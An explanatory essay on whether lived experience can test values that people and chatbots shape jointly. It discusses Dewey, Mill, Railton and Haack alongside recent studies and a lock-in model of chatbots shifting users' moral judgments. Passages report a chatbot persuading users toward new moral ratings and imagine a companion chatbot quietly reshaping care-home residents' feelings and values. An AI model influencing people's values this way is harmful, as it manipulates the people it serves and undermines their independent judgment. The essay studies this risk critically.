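# Lived Experience as a Check on Values That People and AI Shape Together

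## Why would values shaped jointly by people and AI need a check from experience?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on human judgments of which answers are good. People in turn ask chatbots about their health, money and families, and about what is right, and the answers can change what they value. Co-evolved values are values that people and AI systems come to hold by repeatedly influencing each other. An AI system "holds" a value only in the sense that its answers consistently favour it. When people and AI agree on such a value, it may be good, or each side may have absorbed it from the other.

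One possible way to tell these cases apart is to look at what happens to people, and how it feels to them, when someone acts on a value. If a value makes the people who live by it miserable, or keeps failing in practice, that looks like evidence from outside the mutual influence between people and AI. The idea is older than AI. The American philosopher John Dewey wanted people to test values by living by them, and some accounts of moral progress credit much of it to people who told others what they had suffered. But influence can also change how an experience feels and how a person describes it.

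### How ratings and advice feed each other

The most common way to teach a chatbot from human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers turn these choices into a reward, a score that predicts how much people would like an answer, and then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. The choices stand in for values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 research papers on the subject and found that most did not define values and relied on preferences instead. They also found researchers replacing human raters with AI judges, which removes people from part of the process.

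An AI's advice can also shape the values that people then teach it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot several times over a winter whether she must keep visiting a difficult brother, and each time it focuses on her own needs. In spring she compares two answers to a stranger's family question and prefers the one that focuses on the stranger's needs. The developer then uses her choice in training as new evidence of what people value.

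*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether discussing a dilemma with AI shifts people's values. In the study, 200 US adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Most first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a thinking partner, recommend nothing and advocate no values. The rest read a fixed text of considerations generated by the same three models. On a values questionnaire afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, a small to medium effect. The difference had shrunk to near zero by the next task, which involved no AI. Because the comparison group also read AI text, the study isolates the effect of conversation but cannot show any effect of the AI text itself.

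The second experiment found a more lasting effect, using a chatbot that was trying to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the first rating was above five and a stricter one if it was below. Where it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot as likable and convincing as a neutral one that talked about other things. The results call for some caution because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme first ratings tend to drift there anyway.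 Teng and colleagues report that their control analyses ruled out this explanation, but the sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the stricter condition.

Neither team then collected participants' ratings of AI answers, so the last link, from changed values to changed training data, is an inference. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what would happen if that link holds. In the model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and shares their current estimate with the adviser, which pools all the estimates and broadcasts the result. The adviser gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's a weight λ₂. People treat the broadcast as independent information, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count their own opinions twice and become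 overconfident. The adviser learns this inflated confidence from them, and its next broadcast inflates it further.

Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the true number. If it is greater than 1, the group settles on a false number with growing confidence. With 100 people and one adviser, weights λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough to push the product past 1. The people in the model keep measuring, but their new evidence only adds up while the recycled confidence compounds. Contact with the world therefore corrects the group only if it carries enough weight against what people hear back from the adviser.

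Real-world evidence for such a loop is early and patchy. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of conversations between 167,062 users and older GPT models, and found that the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward when new model versions came in. But over the whole period, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Regressions on the most active individual users pointed downward on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers are not certain why the drops occurred.

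Making AI systems better aligned with their users would not obviously weaken the loop in which people and AI shape each other's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) links stronger alignment to greater trust, and greater trust to more influence over the user's values. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, Lang (2025) uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the question of which values an adviser should match once the user's values begin to change. An adviser that holds to the user's original values may block real growth, while one that follows the user's current values may follow changes that it caused. Lang's remedy is an adviser that reasons with the user and points out gaps between stated values and actual behaviour. This would help a person notice drift, but it would not by itself show whether the old values or the new ones were better.

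### What agreement is worth

One might hope to judge jointly shaped values by how well they fit together. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with one's other beliefs. The best-known method of this kind in ethics is John Rawls's, which aims for reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular moral judgments fit together after being adjusted to each other. A person starts from judgments she made while informed, calm, and with nothing to gain, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems weaker when the two conflict. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology.

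According to the input objection, a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly, as the events of a good novel do, while having no contact with what the beliefs are about. For any coherent set of beliefs, there could also be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* recounts the ethical form of this objection, which Richard Brandt made in 1979. He argued that nobody had given a reason to think that how strongly a person holds an initial moral belief corresponds to how credible the belief is. If the initial beliefs have no credibility, it is unclear why fitting them together would make them credible.

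Defenders of the method, T. M. Scanlon among them, answer that the credibility comes from the process. Someone who has weighed many principles and arguments and removed the contradictions from her views is normally more believable than someone who hasn't. That seems right when her arguments come from many sources, but it is much less reassuring when one chatbot has supplied the difficult cases, the candidate principles and the objections to them. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method further, saw a related danger of circularity. He required that the background theories used to support a principle rest partly on judgments other than the ones the principle was meant to fit. Co-evolved values could easily fail a similar requirement, since the user's judgments and the theory that seems to confirm them may have come out of the same conversations.

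The philosopher C. I. Lewis observed that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story becomes probable. Laurence BonJour, unlike Lewis, thought this would hold even if no single witness had any credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out later proofs that favour Lewis. They show that, on the standard reading of independence, if one report alone doesn't change the probability of the story, any number of independent reports won't change it either.

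An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of agreement depends on the witnesses' independence and reliability. Suppose a story has an even chance of being true, and each witness tells it 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One witness raises its probability to 60%, and ten independent witnesses who agree raise it to about 98%. If nine of the ten merely repeat the first, the probability stays at 60%. If each witness is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, it stays at 50%. People and chatbots that have been influencing each other fall somewhere between independent witnesses and witnesses who repeat the first, and nobody can tell where from their agreement alone.

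Values usually come with claims about how people fare, and those claims can be wrong whether or not objective moral truths exist. This answers a reply Rawls could make, that reflective equilibrium does not presuppose such truths and so there may be nothing outside it for a person's values to miss. Most coherentists about ordinary knowledge give a special role to beliefs close to experience, and Susan Haack's foundherentism requires both experience and mutual support among beliefs. For values, the closest thing to an observation is probably the experience of living by them.

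### From an event to a value judgment

Suppose a care home that arranges an evening visitor for each resident brings in a companion chatbot, which gradually replaces the visits. Residents talk to it most nights, staff ask it how to think about the change, and its developer trains it further on both groups' ratings. After a year, residents, staff and chatbot all agree that the arrangement respects the residents' independence, and their principles and judgments fit together well. If they are wrong, what could show it?

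The obvious way to judge the arrangement is by how the residents are doing. There are several steps between an evening in the home and that judgment, and all except the first can be influenced.

| Step | In the care home | How influence can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Nobody visits a resident this evening | It cannot change what has already happened |
| Experience | The evening feels lonely to her, or peaceful | Habit, expectation or the chatbot's company changes the feeling |
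| Interpretation | She takes the feeling for loneliness, or for the strain of learning to manage alone | The chatbot suggests a name for the feeling |
| Report | She tells the staff that she is fine | She wants to please them, or their form leaves no room for a fuller answer |
| Value judgment | She concludes that the arrangement respects her independence | Conversation raises the weight she gives to independence over company |

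The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Teng and colleagues both addressed the last step. Their participants judged situations they had only read about, and those in Hong Kong who judged a manager for promoting his relative did not have to work under him. The results show that conversation can change a value judgment, but not whether it could as easily change the experience of someone living with the consequences.

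The step from interpreting an experience to reporting it is easily influenced, even without a chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats every attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention in forming it. It cites the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, although the odds are identical. A care home's satisfaction form can shape the answers it collects in the same way.

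People may notice that something has gone wrong before they can name the value at stake. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 researchers to keep diaries of moments when an AI assistant's response did not fit the situation. The participants experienced these moments mainly as surprises and breakdowns in a task, and named the values at risk, such as research integrity, only in later workshops. The study's design partly explains that order, since the diaries came before the discussion of values. But the findings do suggest that people can record what went wrong without first agreeing on what it means.

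It matters whether influence has changed a person's report of her experience or the experience itself. If the resident is lonely but says she is fine, a private conversation with someone she trusts might reveal the loneliness. If a year with the chatbot has changed how her evenings feel, an interviewer will find no hidden loneliness. It is then harder to tell whether she is better off. She may be, because her evenings no longer feel lonely, or she may have stopped missing something she still lacks, in which case her contentment is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for her.

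### Three conditions for a useful check

In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that feelings can be evidence about values. To count as evidence, she says, a state of mind must represent the world as being some way, be independent of what it is evidence for, and respond to how the world is. Her example is Diane, who goes into politics eager for office and finds the life intolerable. The backbiting dispirits her, fundraising compromises her, and even her victories feel hollow. Since she wanted and expected the opposite, her dismay cannot be merely a product of the values she brought with her.

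A useful check on values that people and AI shape together must meet three conditions. Its result must depend on how people's lives go. The values being tested must not determine that result in advance. The result must also be able to contradict those values, so somebody has to be willing to count some outcome against them.

Researchers can break the second condition without being dishonest, just by where they look for evidence. Anderson discusses studies of divorce that recruited families from psychological clinics, which over-represents people who are coping badly and so favours the view of divorce as a lasting trauma. Another team recruited families from court records and asked about gains as well as losses. It found that 70% of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. The team's feminist values shaped its questions but did not guarantee that answer.

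The third condition can fail even when the evidence is good, because people can reinterpret whatever turns up. Anderson imagines that Diane finds a victory hollow, and her colleague Sharon tells her it will look like a turning point in the long run. Sharon may be right, and feelings should be open to this kind of correction. But a chatbot could offer Diane such a reinterpretation every evening, for every disappointment. Anderson's safeguard is that longer experience can also test Sharon's claim. If the promised turning point never comes, Diane's first reaction was the better guide.

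In the care home, the rating a resident gives at the end of each chat fails the first condition, because it measures how pleasant the conversation was and could stay high while the rest of her life got worse. Asking her in a survey whether she values her new independence fails the second, because the question presupposes the value it is meant to test. Better measures are whether residents eat and sleep as well as before, how often they ring for staff at night with nothing in particular to ask, and whether those who start getting visits again want to give them up. Even these measures will be useless if the home has already decided to treat every sign of distress as a stage in learning to be independent, so the staff would have to say beforehand which results would lead them to bring the visitors back.

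## How can the consequences of living by a value test it?

Suppose the care home's staff do say beforehand which results would lead them to bring the evening visitors back. They still need a reason to think that those results would count against the value itself, since they might only show that it is hard to live by. John Dewey (1859–1952) offered one. He thought that a value judgment contains a prediction about how people will find things once they have acted on it, and that this prediction can turn out wrong. The evidence is then what living by the value does to people and how it feels to them.

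Dewey watched the United States change from a rural country into an industrial one, and he thought its inherited moral rules suited a society that was disappearing. He responded by proposing a method rather than a better supreme principle. With this method, people could keep correcting their value judgments, much as scientists correct their hypotheses.

### How a stomach ache starts an inquiry

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that Dewey's theory starts from the difference between valuing and evaluation. To value a thing is to like it and tend to go after it, which may take no thought. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream cone is valuing it. If she says that she likes ice cream, she is reporting that she values it, but she hasn't made a value judgment. She makes one only when she decides whether ice cream is worth having.

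People rarely ask such questions while their habits are working. They follow habits without noticing them, and a habit can outlive the reasons for it, as when a group keeps avoiding a food long after everyone has forgotten why. Inquiry begins when something blocks a habit. The means it depends on may run out, or circumstances may change so that an old habit starts to do harm. At first a person may feel only unease, so part of the inquiry is working out what the problem is.

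The encyclopedia's example is a woman who loves ice cream but cannot digest lactose, the sugar in milk. She gets stomach aches and traces them to the ice cream. She could give it up, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or buy a lactose-free kind. She imagines each option in some detail, asking whether the pills have side effects and whether the lactose-free kind tastes good. She concludes that the lactose-free kind is best, because it tastes just as good and pills are a bother.

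For Dewey, a value judgment has the form "if I do this, certain things will follow, and I will value them." Suppose a woman whose usual ice cream upsets her stomach decides to switch to a new one. She could be wrong about cause and effect, because the new ice cream might upset her stomach too. She could also be wrong about what she would value, because it might agree with her but taste of chalk. She has to eat it to find out. Pamental (2000), in *The Structure of Dewey's Scientific Ethics*, adds that such a judgment always refers to a particular situation and aim. Even after repeated success, it is a rule of thumb for similar cases, and people should be ready to revise it when conditions change.

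The woman enjoyed every cone she ate, so if she had rated each one as she finished it, the ratings would have stayed high despite the stomach aches that followed. A resident's ratings of her evening chats can miss later effects in the same way. The woman's stomach aches were also unusually easy to link to ice cream, because they came soon after eating, came every time, and did not depend on her opinion of ice cream. The effects of a value such as independence may take years to appear, and by then many other things in a person's life will have changed.

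### How means and ends revise each other

Dewey argued that people do not have a finished end in mind until they know what reaching it involves, so looking for a means can lead them to revise the end. This responds to a possible objection that the woman's experiment tested only how to get dessert without pain, not whether that was worth wanting. In one of Dewey's examples, a person walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She finds only one way across, a log that is narrow at one end. She has poor balance and could hurt herself badly, and the lake begins to look less attractive. If she then saw a hungry bear on the far side, she might not want to cross at all.

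Dewey also described a man buying a suit. The man usually cares more about durability and a low price than about style, but this suit is for job interviews, and a new job would pay much better. He could buy something stylish that he will still like once he is richer, or something that only has to last through the interviews. His old priorities do not settle the choice, because he formed them for a different kind of purchase. He has to decide again how much style matters for this suit, and he may come to care about style more than before.

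An end can also be a means to something further, so people can compare ends by what they lead to. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, gives the example of a mariner who sees a storm ahead and must choose among three ports. The safest would delay the voyage and bring financial penalties, another is less safe but quicker, and his home port would also cost him money but would let the crew see their families. The port he picks becomes his immediate end, but he picks it by asking how it would affect the voyage and the people on board. He could later evaluate the voyage in the same way.

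In the care home, everyone might at first accept independence as a goal. If the staff then learn that residents become independent by ceasing to expect anyone to come, they have learned something about the goal as well as the chatbot. They may decide that this is not what they meant by independence.

### Desires, demands, and praise and blame

So far, the person who acts on a value has also been the one who judges how it went. Dewey thought this left out most of morality. He held that the main schools of moral philosophy had each found a real source of evidence and mistaken it for the whole of ethics. People's considered desires are evidence about what is good, their demands on one another are evidence about what is right, and their praise and blame are evidence about which character traits are virtues.

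Dewey called these sources independent because none reduces to another. Welchman explains that demands come from shared practices, such as raising children or trading, whose rules bind participants whether or not they feel like complying. Admiration is often spontaneous, and people can admire a trait that serves nobody's purposes. A person can therefore get what she wanted and still face a fair complaint, or treat everyone fairly and still strike them as cold.

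After people act on a value, any new regrets, complaints or disapproval count against it. A resident may be content with the chatbot while her daughter complains that nobody told her the visits had stopped, and a visiting nurse may think less of staff who let them stop. None of these reactions is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a regret may be an old habit resisting change, that a complaint may be unreasonable, and that disapproval may come from a closed mind. In Dewey's method, each of these explanations is a further hypothesis to test.

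Three sources of different kinds may still lack the independence of good witnesses. If the resident, her daughter and the nurse all ask the same chatbot what to think, it can push a desire, a demand and a judgment of character in the same direction. Dewey worried about a related problem with power. He wrote that people in authority are likely to be isolated from the real needs of others even when they mean well. He concluded that moral inquiry has to include everyone a decision affects, and that people carry it out through democracy, understood as a way of living together.

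### John Stuart Mill's breakdown

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, used the term "experiment in living" for acting on a value or way of life and judging it by the results. He had been through one himself. His father, James Mill, educated him at home to be the best possible advocate for Jeremy Bentham's ideas. Bentham held that the good life has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain and that laws and actions should aim at the greatest happiness. Mill read Bentham at fifteen and decided to become a reformer of the world. "My conception of my own happiness was entirely identified with this object," he wrote, in a passage that Levine quotes in *John Stuart Mill, Stoic*.

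In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, Mill stopped taking pleasure in anything. He asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at that instant, and realized he would not. "I seemed to have nothing left to live for," he recalled. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, traces the collapse to Mill's upbringing, which had starved his capacities to respond to beauty and feel affection. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, as did his later love for Harriet Taylor. Mill still believed that actions are right because of their good consequences for people's lives, but he changed his mind about what makes a life go well, and cultivating the feelings became central to his ethics.

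In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), Anderson treats Mill's crisis as a valid test of Bentham's conception of the good, and concludes that the conception failed. She holds that a conception of the good must give a person a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling, and must explain both why she fell into crisis and why she recovered. In *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), Schliesser argues that James Mill performed the experiment on his son, and that the son could refute the theory because he had the crisis and found no remedy for it in Bentham.

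Mill's misery, like Diane's dismay at political life, was the opposite of what he had wanted and expected, and he was willing to count it against his values. His case is encouraging for anyone who worries about values that people absorb from their surroundings, because few people can have absorbed a value more thoroughly. His education had shaped his beliefs, work and hopes, yet he still stopped enjoying the life it had prepared him for.

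It is harder to say whether Mill's breakdown depended on the fault he blamed in Bentham's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* mentions his intense studies and the weight of expectation on him. He might have collapsed from exhaustion whatever he believed. Clark considers another reading, in which Mill's tastes simply changed with age, from politics to poetry and love. Pleasure would then still be the only thing that made his life good, as Bentham had said. Clark replies that this doesn't match Mill's own experience of discovering needs that his education had starved.

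That reply relies on Mill's interpretation of what happened to him, which he wrote down decades later, after working out a theory that it supported. His crucial question was also about an imagined success, since the reforms had not happened. His lack of pleasure was real, but one life without a comparison cannot rule out other explanations for it. We also don't know how many people brought up just as strictly on some other creed never had a crisis.

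### Lonnie's thirst and the discontent of neglected groups

A case with a known physical cause leaves less room for such disputes. In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete information and faultless reasoning, to work out what would be good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. That choice rests on facts about Lonnie's body and the drinks available, which hold whatever Lonnie believes. In Railton's terms, these facts give Lonnie an objective interest in drinking clear liquids.

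Lonnie can move towards this interest without understanding it. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, chooses it because it is familiar, and drinks several bottles that day. The next morning he feels much better. After a few more trips like this one, he wants clear drinks instead of milk when he is ill abroad, though he may never learn why. His wants changed through trial and error, without the investigation that the woman with the stomach aches needed.

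Railton says a reality can correct people in this way only if it is independent of what they think and can affect what they come to think and want. He expects human beings to have some mechanism for such correction, because creatures that felt no better when they met their needs than when they didn't would hardly have survived. He compares this to the argument that human eyes should be able to detect animals the size of our predators, and admits that both arguments have a certain "breezy plausibility".

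The mechanism can also fail badly. Railton says that people's wants may at any time differ from their interests by any amount, and that someone can live a normal life without ever noticing one of her most basic interests. Through culture, people can learn from other lives, but they can also learn to want what is bad for them. His example is refined sugar. Its consumption kept rising even in societies that knew it was unhealthy, in part because of its effects on the body and in part because production and consumption each increased the other. A comforting chatbot could be like Lonnie's 7-Up, which met a need he couldn't identify, or like sugar, which people keep wanting although it harms them.

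Railton applies the same idea to societies. He counts an arrangement as morally right to the degree that it would be rational if everyone had full information and everyone's interests counted equally. A society that gives too little weight to some group's interests creates a potential for unrest. Low morale, alienation and weakening authority can appear while everybody still believes the society is just, and they help explain why some people later stop believing it. The group and its allies then press for norms that give the group's interests more weight. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining.

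This social pressure is far less dependable than a stomach ache. A group's upbringing may keep its members from wanting what is in their interest, so that they feel no frustration. They may be too scattered or frightened to organise, and children and future generations cannot organise at all. Railton points out that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years, and he claims only that people can make qualified use of history as something like experimental evidence. Care home residents are also badly placed to press for change, since many are frail and depend on the staff they would have to complain about. Their silence is not strong evidence that the arrangement suits them.

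### Can every outlook pass its own test?

The standard objection to Dewey, as Rydenfelt calls it in *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics* (2023), is that people judge results by values they already hold. Rydenfelt takes his version from the bioethicist John Arras, who read Dewey as treating moral views as predictions of what will happen if people uphold certain values. Living by a set of values may well produce the characters and society that go with them, but this doesn't show which characters or society to want. In ethics, Arras wrote, "it is unclear what would count as a successful or fruitful result". One defender of Dewey answered that a surgeon can check how well a patient recovers. Rydenfelt replies that this assumes recovery is the right goal, which a successful operation cannot confirm.

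Robert Owen's work at New Lanark, a factory village in Scotland, shows how easily this can happen. Owen, later a famous socialist, was then a mill owner with views close to Bentham's. He housed his workers better, educated them and put off child labour, and he made a lot of money from the business. Schliesser recounts that Owen called the village an experiment and declared that it had proved his principles for all times and circumstances. Owen wanted an orderly, productive population that committed fewer crimes, and he judged the experiment by whether he got one. He also taught the villagers his principles from an early age, so their approval would have been weak evidence for those principles. New Lanark seemed to favour the outlook that Mill's breakdown counted against. But Owen left no protocols or data that would let others check his verdict.

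Dewey argued that acting on a value tests the end as well as the means. People who get what they wanted can find that it wasn't worth having, or wasn't worth what it took to get. He thought it was common sense that people can change their desires by learning what happens when they act on them. Owen's experiment would have been a better test if he had asked the people who had to live with order and productivity what they were like, and had let their answers count against his principles.

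The objector can ask what a person uses to judge that an end wasn't worth having. The walker at the ditch gave up the lake because she did not want to get hurt, a wish she had before she got there. Dewey conceded that judgment at some point meets "the brute act of holding something dear", but he added that no attachment has to stay beyond question for good. The walker relies on her fear of injury today, but she might later question it if she finds that it has kept her from too much. At any given time, though, she has to take some things for granted to judge the rest.

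Rydenfelt argues that scientists are in the same position. On one common account of confirmation, a scientific hypothesis implies an observation only with the help of background assumptions. If the observation doesn't occur, the hypothesis or an assumption may be wrong, and researchers have to find out which. He proposes treating policies the same way. People can observe whether a policy achieved its ends, and their feelings about the outcome can support judgments about whether those ends were desirable.

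This gives feelings the role that observations have in science. Rydenfelt draws on Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who helped found pragmatism, the tradition to which Dewey belonged. Peirce regarded a feeling as a response to something, which can fit its object well or badly. A feeling can lead to a true or false judgment, though the feeling itself is neither. Rydenfelt accepts that medication, drink, culture and existing moral views all change what people feel, and that people care more about a relative than about a stranger. He concludes that feelings are evidence only when researchers also examine the conditions that produced them. He adds that scientific observation also depends on the observer's background, yet the physical sciences have reached objective conclusions.

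The comparison shows that relying on prior assumptions does not by itself make a test worthless, but it gives less support to the idea that feelings are good enough instruments. A scientist who doubts a thermometer can check it against one that works on a different principle. Someone who doubts a resident's contentment also needs a second source, such as her appetite. Rydenfelt admits that judgments based on emotion are still imprecise but attributes this to practical obstacles. Dewey said much the same in the 1930s, and the fact that the obstacles have lasted so long is some reason to doubt that they are only practical.

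Rydenfelt also says that people can often test a policy in imagination, because imagining its consequences is enough to arouse the relevant feelings. This would spare them some harmful experiments. But if a chatbot has helped form a person's values, it may also have supplied the consequences she imagines, and her reaction to them would then be poor evidence about those values. She may learn more from consequences she did not expect.

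### How much circularity remains

A test is fully circular when the value being tested also supplies the standard, as in the survey about residents' independence. The woman with the stomach aches had a better test because she judged ice cream by the pain it caused, and her dislike of pain did not come from her love of ice cream. Her test assumed that pain is worth avoiding, but the result could still count against the value she was testing.

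Supporters of rival outlooks can sometimes find a standard that none of them invented. Welchman derives from Dewey a "thin" account of welfare that should hold across cultures. People need to avoid threats to their lives, their capacities and the resources they depend on, and to maintain cooperative communities. They need to do both in ways that give their own interests and tastes an outlet. Failing to meet these needs can count against a way of life, whatever its followers think of it. Welchman cautions that a real person can rarely work out what is best from these needs alone, because people also rely on their culture's fuller ideas of a good life.

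Two care homes could therefore both pass this test, one built around independence and the other around companionship, if the residents of each were healthy and none wished to move. Dewey would have accepted that result, because he thought there was no single best way of life, just as there is no one ideal house for all times and places. The test is also weak against someone who values hardship for its own sake. His suffering does not prove him wrong, although he would have to reconsider if he had expected it to bring him peace and it never did.

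Consequences help even less in deciding whose interests matter. A landlord who cares nothing for his tenants can see that they are miserable and feel no pressure to change his mind. As Welchman presents him, Dewey answers that people whose interests the landlord ignores will oppose him or withhold their cooperation, and his own plans will suffer. But this works only if the tenants have some power over him. Railton builds equal concern for everyone into his definition of moral rightness, and he acknowledges that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory. The tenants' misery is evidence that the arrangement is bad for them, but we can conclude that the landlord ought to change it only if we already think their interests matter.

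The consequences of living by a co-evolved value are a weaker test of it if the influence that produced the value also changed the standard by which people judge it. A year of conversation with a chatbot could plausibly change what a resident means by independence, and with it her idea of a good evening. It is less likely to change whether hunger or a sleepless night bothers her. Measures such as hunger and sleep make the test less circular, though they leave out much of what she cares about.

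## How can experience enter a web of beliefs that support one another?

Even hunger and sleeplessness need interpreting. If a night carer finds a resident awake at three in the morning, she may put it down to age, a late cup of tea or loneliness, and her choice will depend on what else she believes about the home. If she already thinks the chatbot is good for the residents, loneliness may be the last explanation she considers. To use such a night as evidence, we need to explain how an experience can count for or against beliefs that already support one another.

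Susan Haack's foundherentism is such an account, for beliefs about matters of fact. Its name combines those of foundationalism and coherentism, the two theories she wanted to replace. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are basic, needing no support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs rest on these. Coherentists look only at how beliefs fit together. Haack agrees with foundationalists that experience matters, and with coherentists that any belief can gain support from others.

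### Clues and crossing entries

Haack's model is a crossword puzzle. The clues stand for a person's experience, and the entries she has already filled in stand for her other beliefs. Tramel (2008), in *Haack's foundherentism is a foundationalism*, quotes the three things on which the degree of justification depends in her theory:

- **Supportiveness** is how well the evidence supports the belief. In the puzzle, it is how well an entry fits its clue and the letters that cross it.
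- **Independent security** is how well justified the supporting beliefs are, leaving aside the belief in question.
- **Comprehensiveness** is how much of the relevant evidence the person has included. In the puzzle, it is how many of the crossing entries she has filled in.

Franco (2023) explains in *O funderentismo de Susan Haack e o duplo aspecto dos julgamentos morais* that, for Haack, evidence is more conclusive the less room it leaves for alternatives. Strong support is not enough by itself, since the evidence may be incomplete. A carer who has read only the residents' evening ratings may have evidence that fits "the residents are content" very well, but it leaves out everything that happens after lights-out.

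Independent security, the support a belief has apart from the belief it is being used to support, keeps mutual support from being circular. Suppose a crossword solver writes OWL for "night bird", and the W is also the first letter of WINTER, her answer to "cold season". Each answer makes her more confident in the other. To work out how much WINTER supports OWL, she covers up OWL and asks what other reasons she has for WINTER. She has its clue, and perhaps other crossing letters, so WINTER gives OWL some support. If her only reason for writing WINTER had been the W in OWL, it could not support OWL at all.

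The same procedure works on values. A user may believe that independence matters more than company because a chatbot keeps telling her so, and she may trust the chatbot on such questions because it agrees with her about independence. If she sets aside either belief, the other has no support. She would need some other reason, such as having seen people do well on their own.

Haack compares justified beliefs to crossword entries and experience to the clues. In course notes for the University of Colorado, *Susan Haack's Foundherentist Theory of Empirical Justification*, the philosopher Michael Tooley points out that an ordinary crossword has a clue for every entry, whereas Haack lets experience support a belief indirectly, through other beliefs. He asks whether a massive crossword with a single clue could represent a set of justified beliefs, and finds no answer in her account. This gap matters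 for co-evolved values because people may hold many of them and have relevant experience of only a few.

### How an experience can be a reason

Beliefs can imply or contradict one another because they have content that can be true or false, which a pang of hunger lacks. Karl Popper and Donald Davidson concluded that an experience can cause a belief but cannot justify it. Haack agrees that experiences only cause beliefs, but she thinks causes are relevant to justification. In *Reply to BonJour* (1997), she argues that how justified someone is depends on why they believe something as well as on what they believe. If two people believe the same thing, the one who believes it on stronger evidence is more justified.

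Haack's theory therefore has three stages. The first is to find what causes a person to hold the belief now, which may include what she sees, remembers and notices in herself, and what else she believes. The second is to put this evidence into words by listing the contents of her other beliefs and adding true statements about the experiences she is having, even if she hasn't thought of these statements herself. The third is to judge the whole list by the three standards. In Haack's example, someone thinks there is a woodpecker in a tree. She sees the bird in daylight from ten feet away, but it is against the light and looks blurry, so her belief has some support and could have more.

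Two carers may both believe that a resident is lonely, one from sitting with her at night and the other from reading a summary that the chatbot wrote. Their evidence differs, and the second carer's belief is only as good as her reasons for trusting the summary. Haack's theory also implies that an experience supports a belief only if it helps to cause that belief. A resident may enjoy her evenings but approve of the arrangement only because the chatbot has persuaded her to. Her enjoyment might be good evidence for somebody else, but her own approval isn't based on it. One sign of this would be that she kept approving after the evenings turned bad.

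In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), Laurence BonJour, Haack's main critic, objects that she describes an experience by what would normally produce it, such as looking at a rabbit three feet away in good light, without explaining how the person herself gets from a wordless experience to that description. He finds it mysterious how an experience could justify anything if it is merely a cause.

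Haack replies that she is spelling out standards that people already use. When people judge whether someone has good evidence, they consider how things look to that person, and they assume that people normally perceive things around them. They also consider what a normal observer can tell. Someone who looks at a day-old chick and believes it is female has poor support for that belief, because normal observers cannot see its sex. Haack admits that these standards would fail if an evil demon were producing all our experiences, but she thinks nothing could indicate truth in that case.

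That answer is reasonable for rabbits but less reassuring for feelings, because we know much less about what a normal person would feel after an evening alone. Even without a demon, a year with a chatbot could change what that person would feel.

### BonJour's observation requirement

BonJour had earlier tried to make room for experience while remaining a coherentist. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he noted that some beliefs simply come to people, such as the belief, on looking at a desk, that there is a red book on it. He called these beliefs cognitively spontaneous. Observation may produce them, but he held that only an argument from other beliefs can justify them. The argument about the book runs roughly like this:

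1. I have a spontaneous visual belief that there is a red book on the desk.
2. The lighting is normal and I am not hallucinating.
3. Spontaneous visual beliefs in such conditions are likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

BonJour added an "Observation Requirement" to make sure experience played a part. A set of beliefs could be a candidate for empirical justification only if it contained laws under which various kinds of spontaneous belief are highly reliable.

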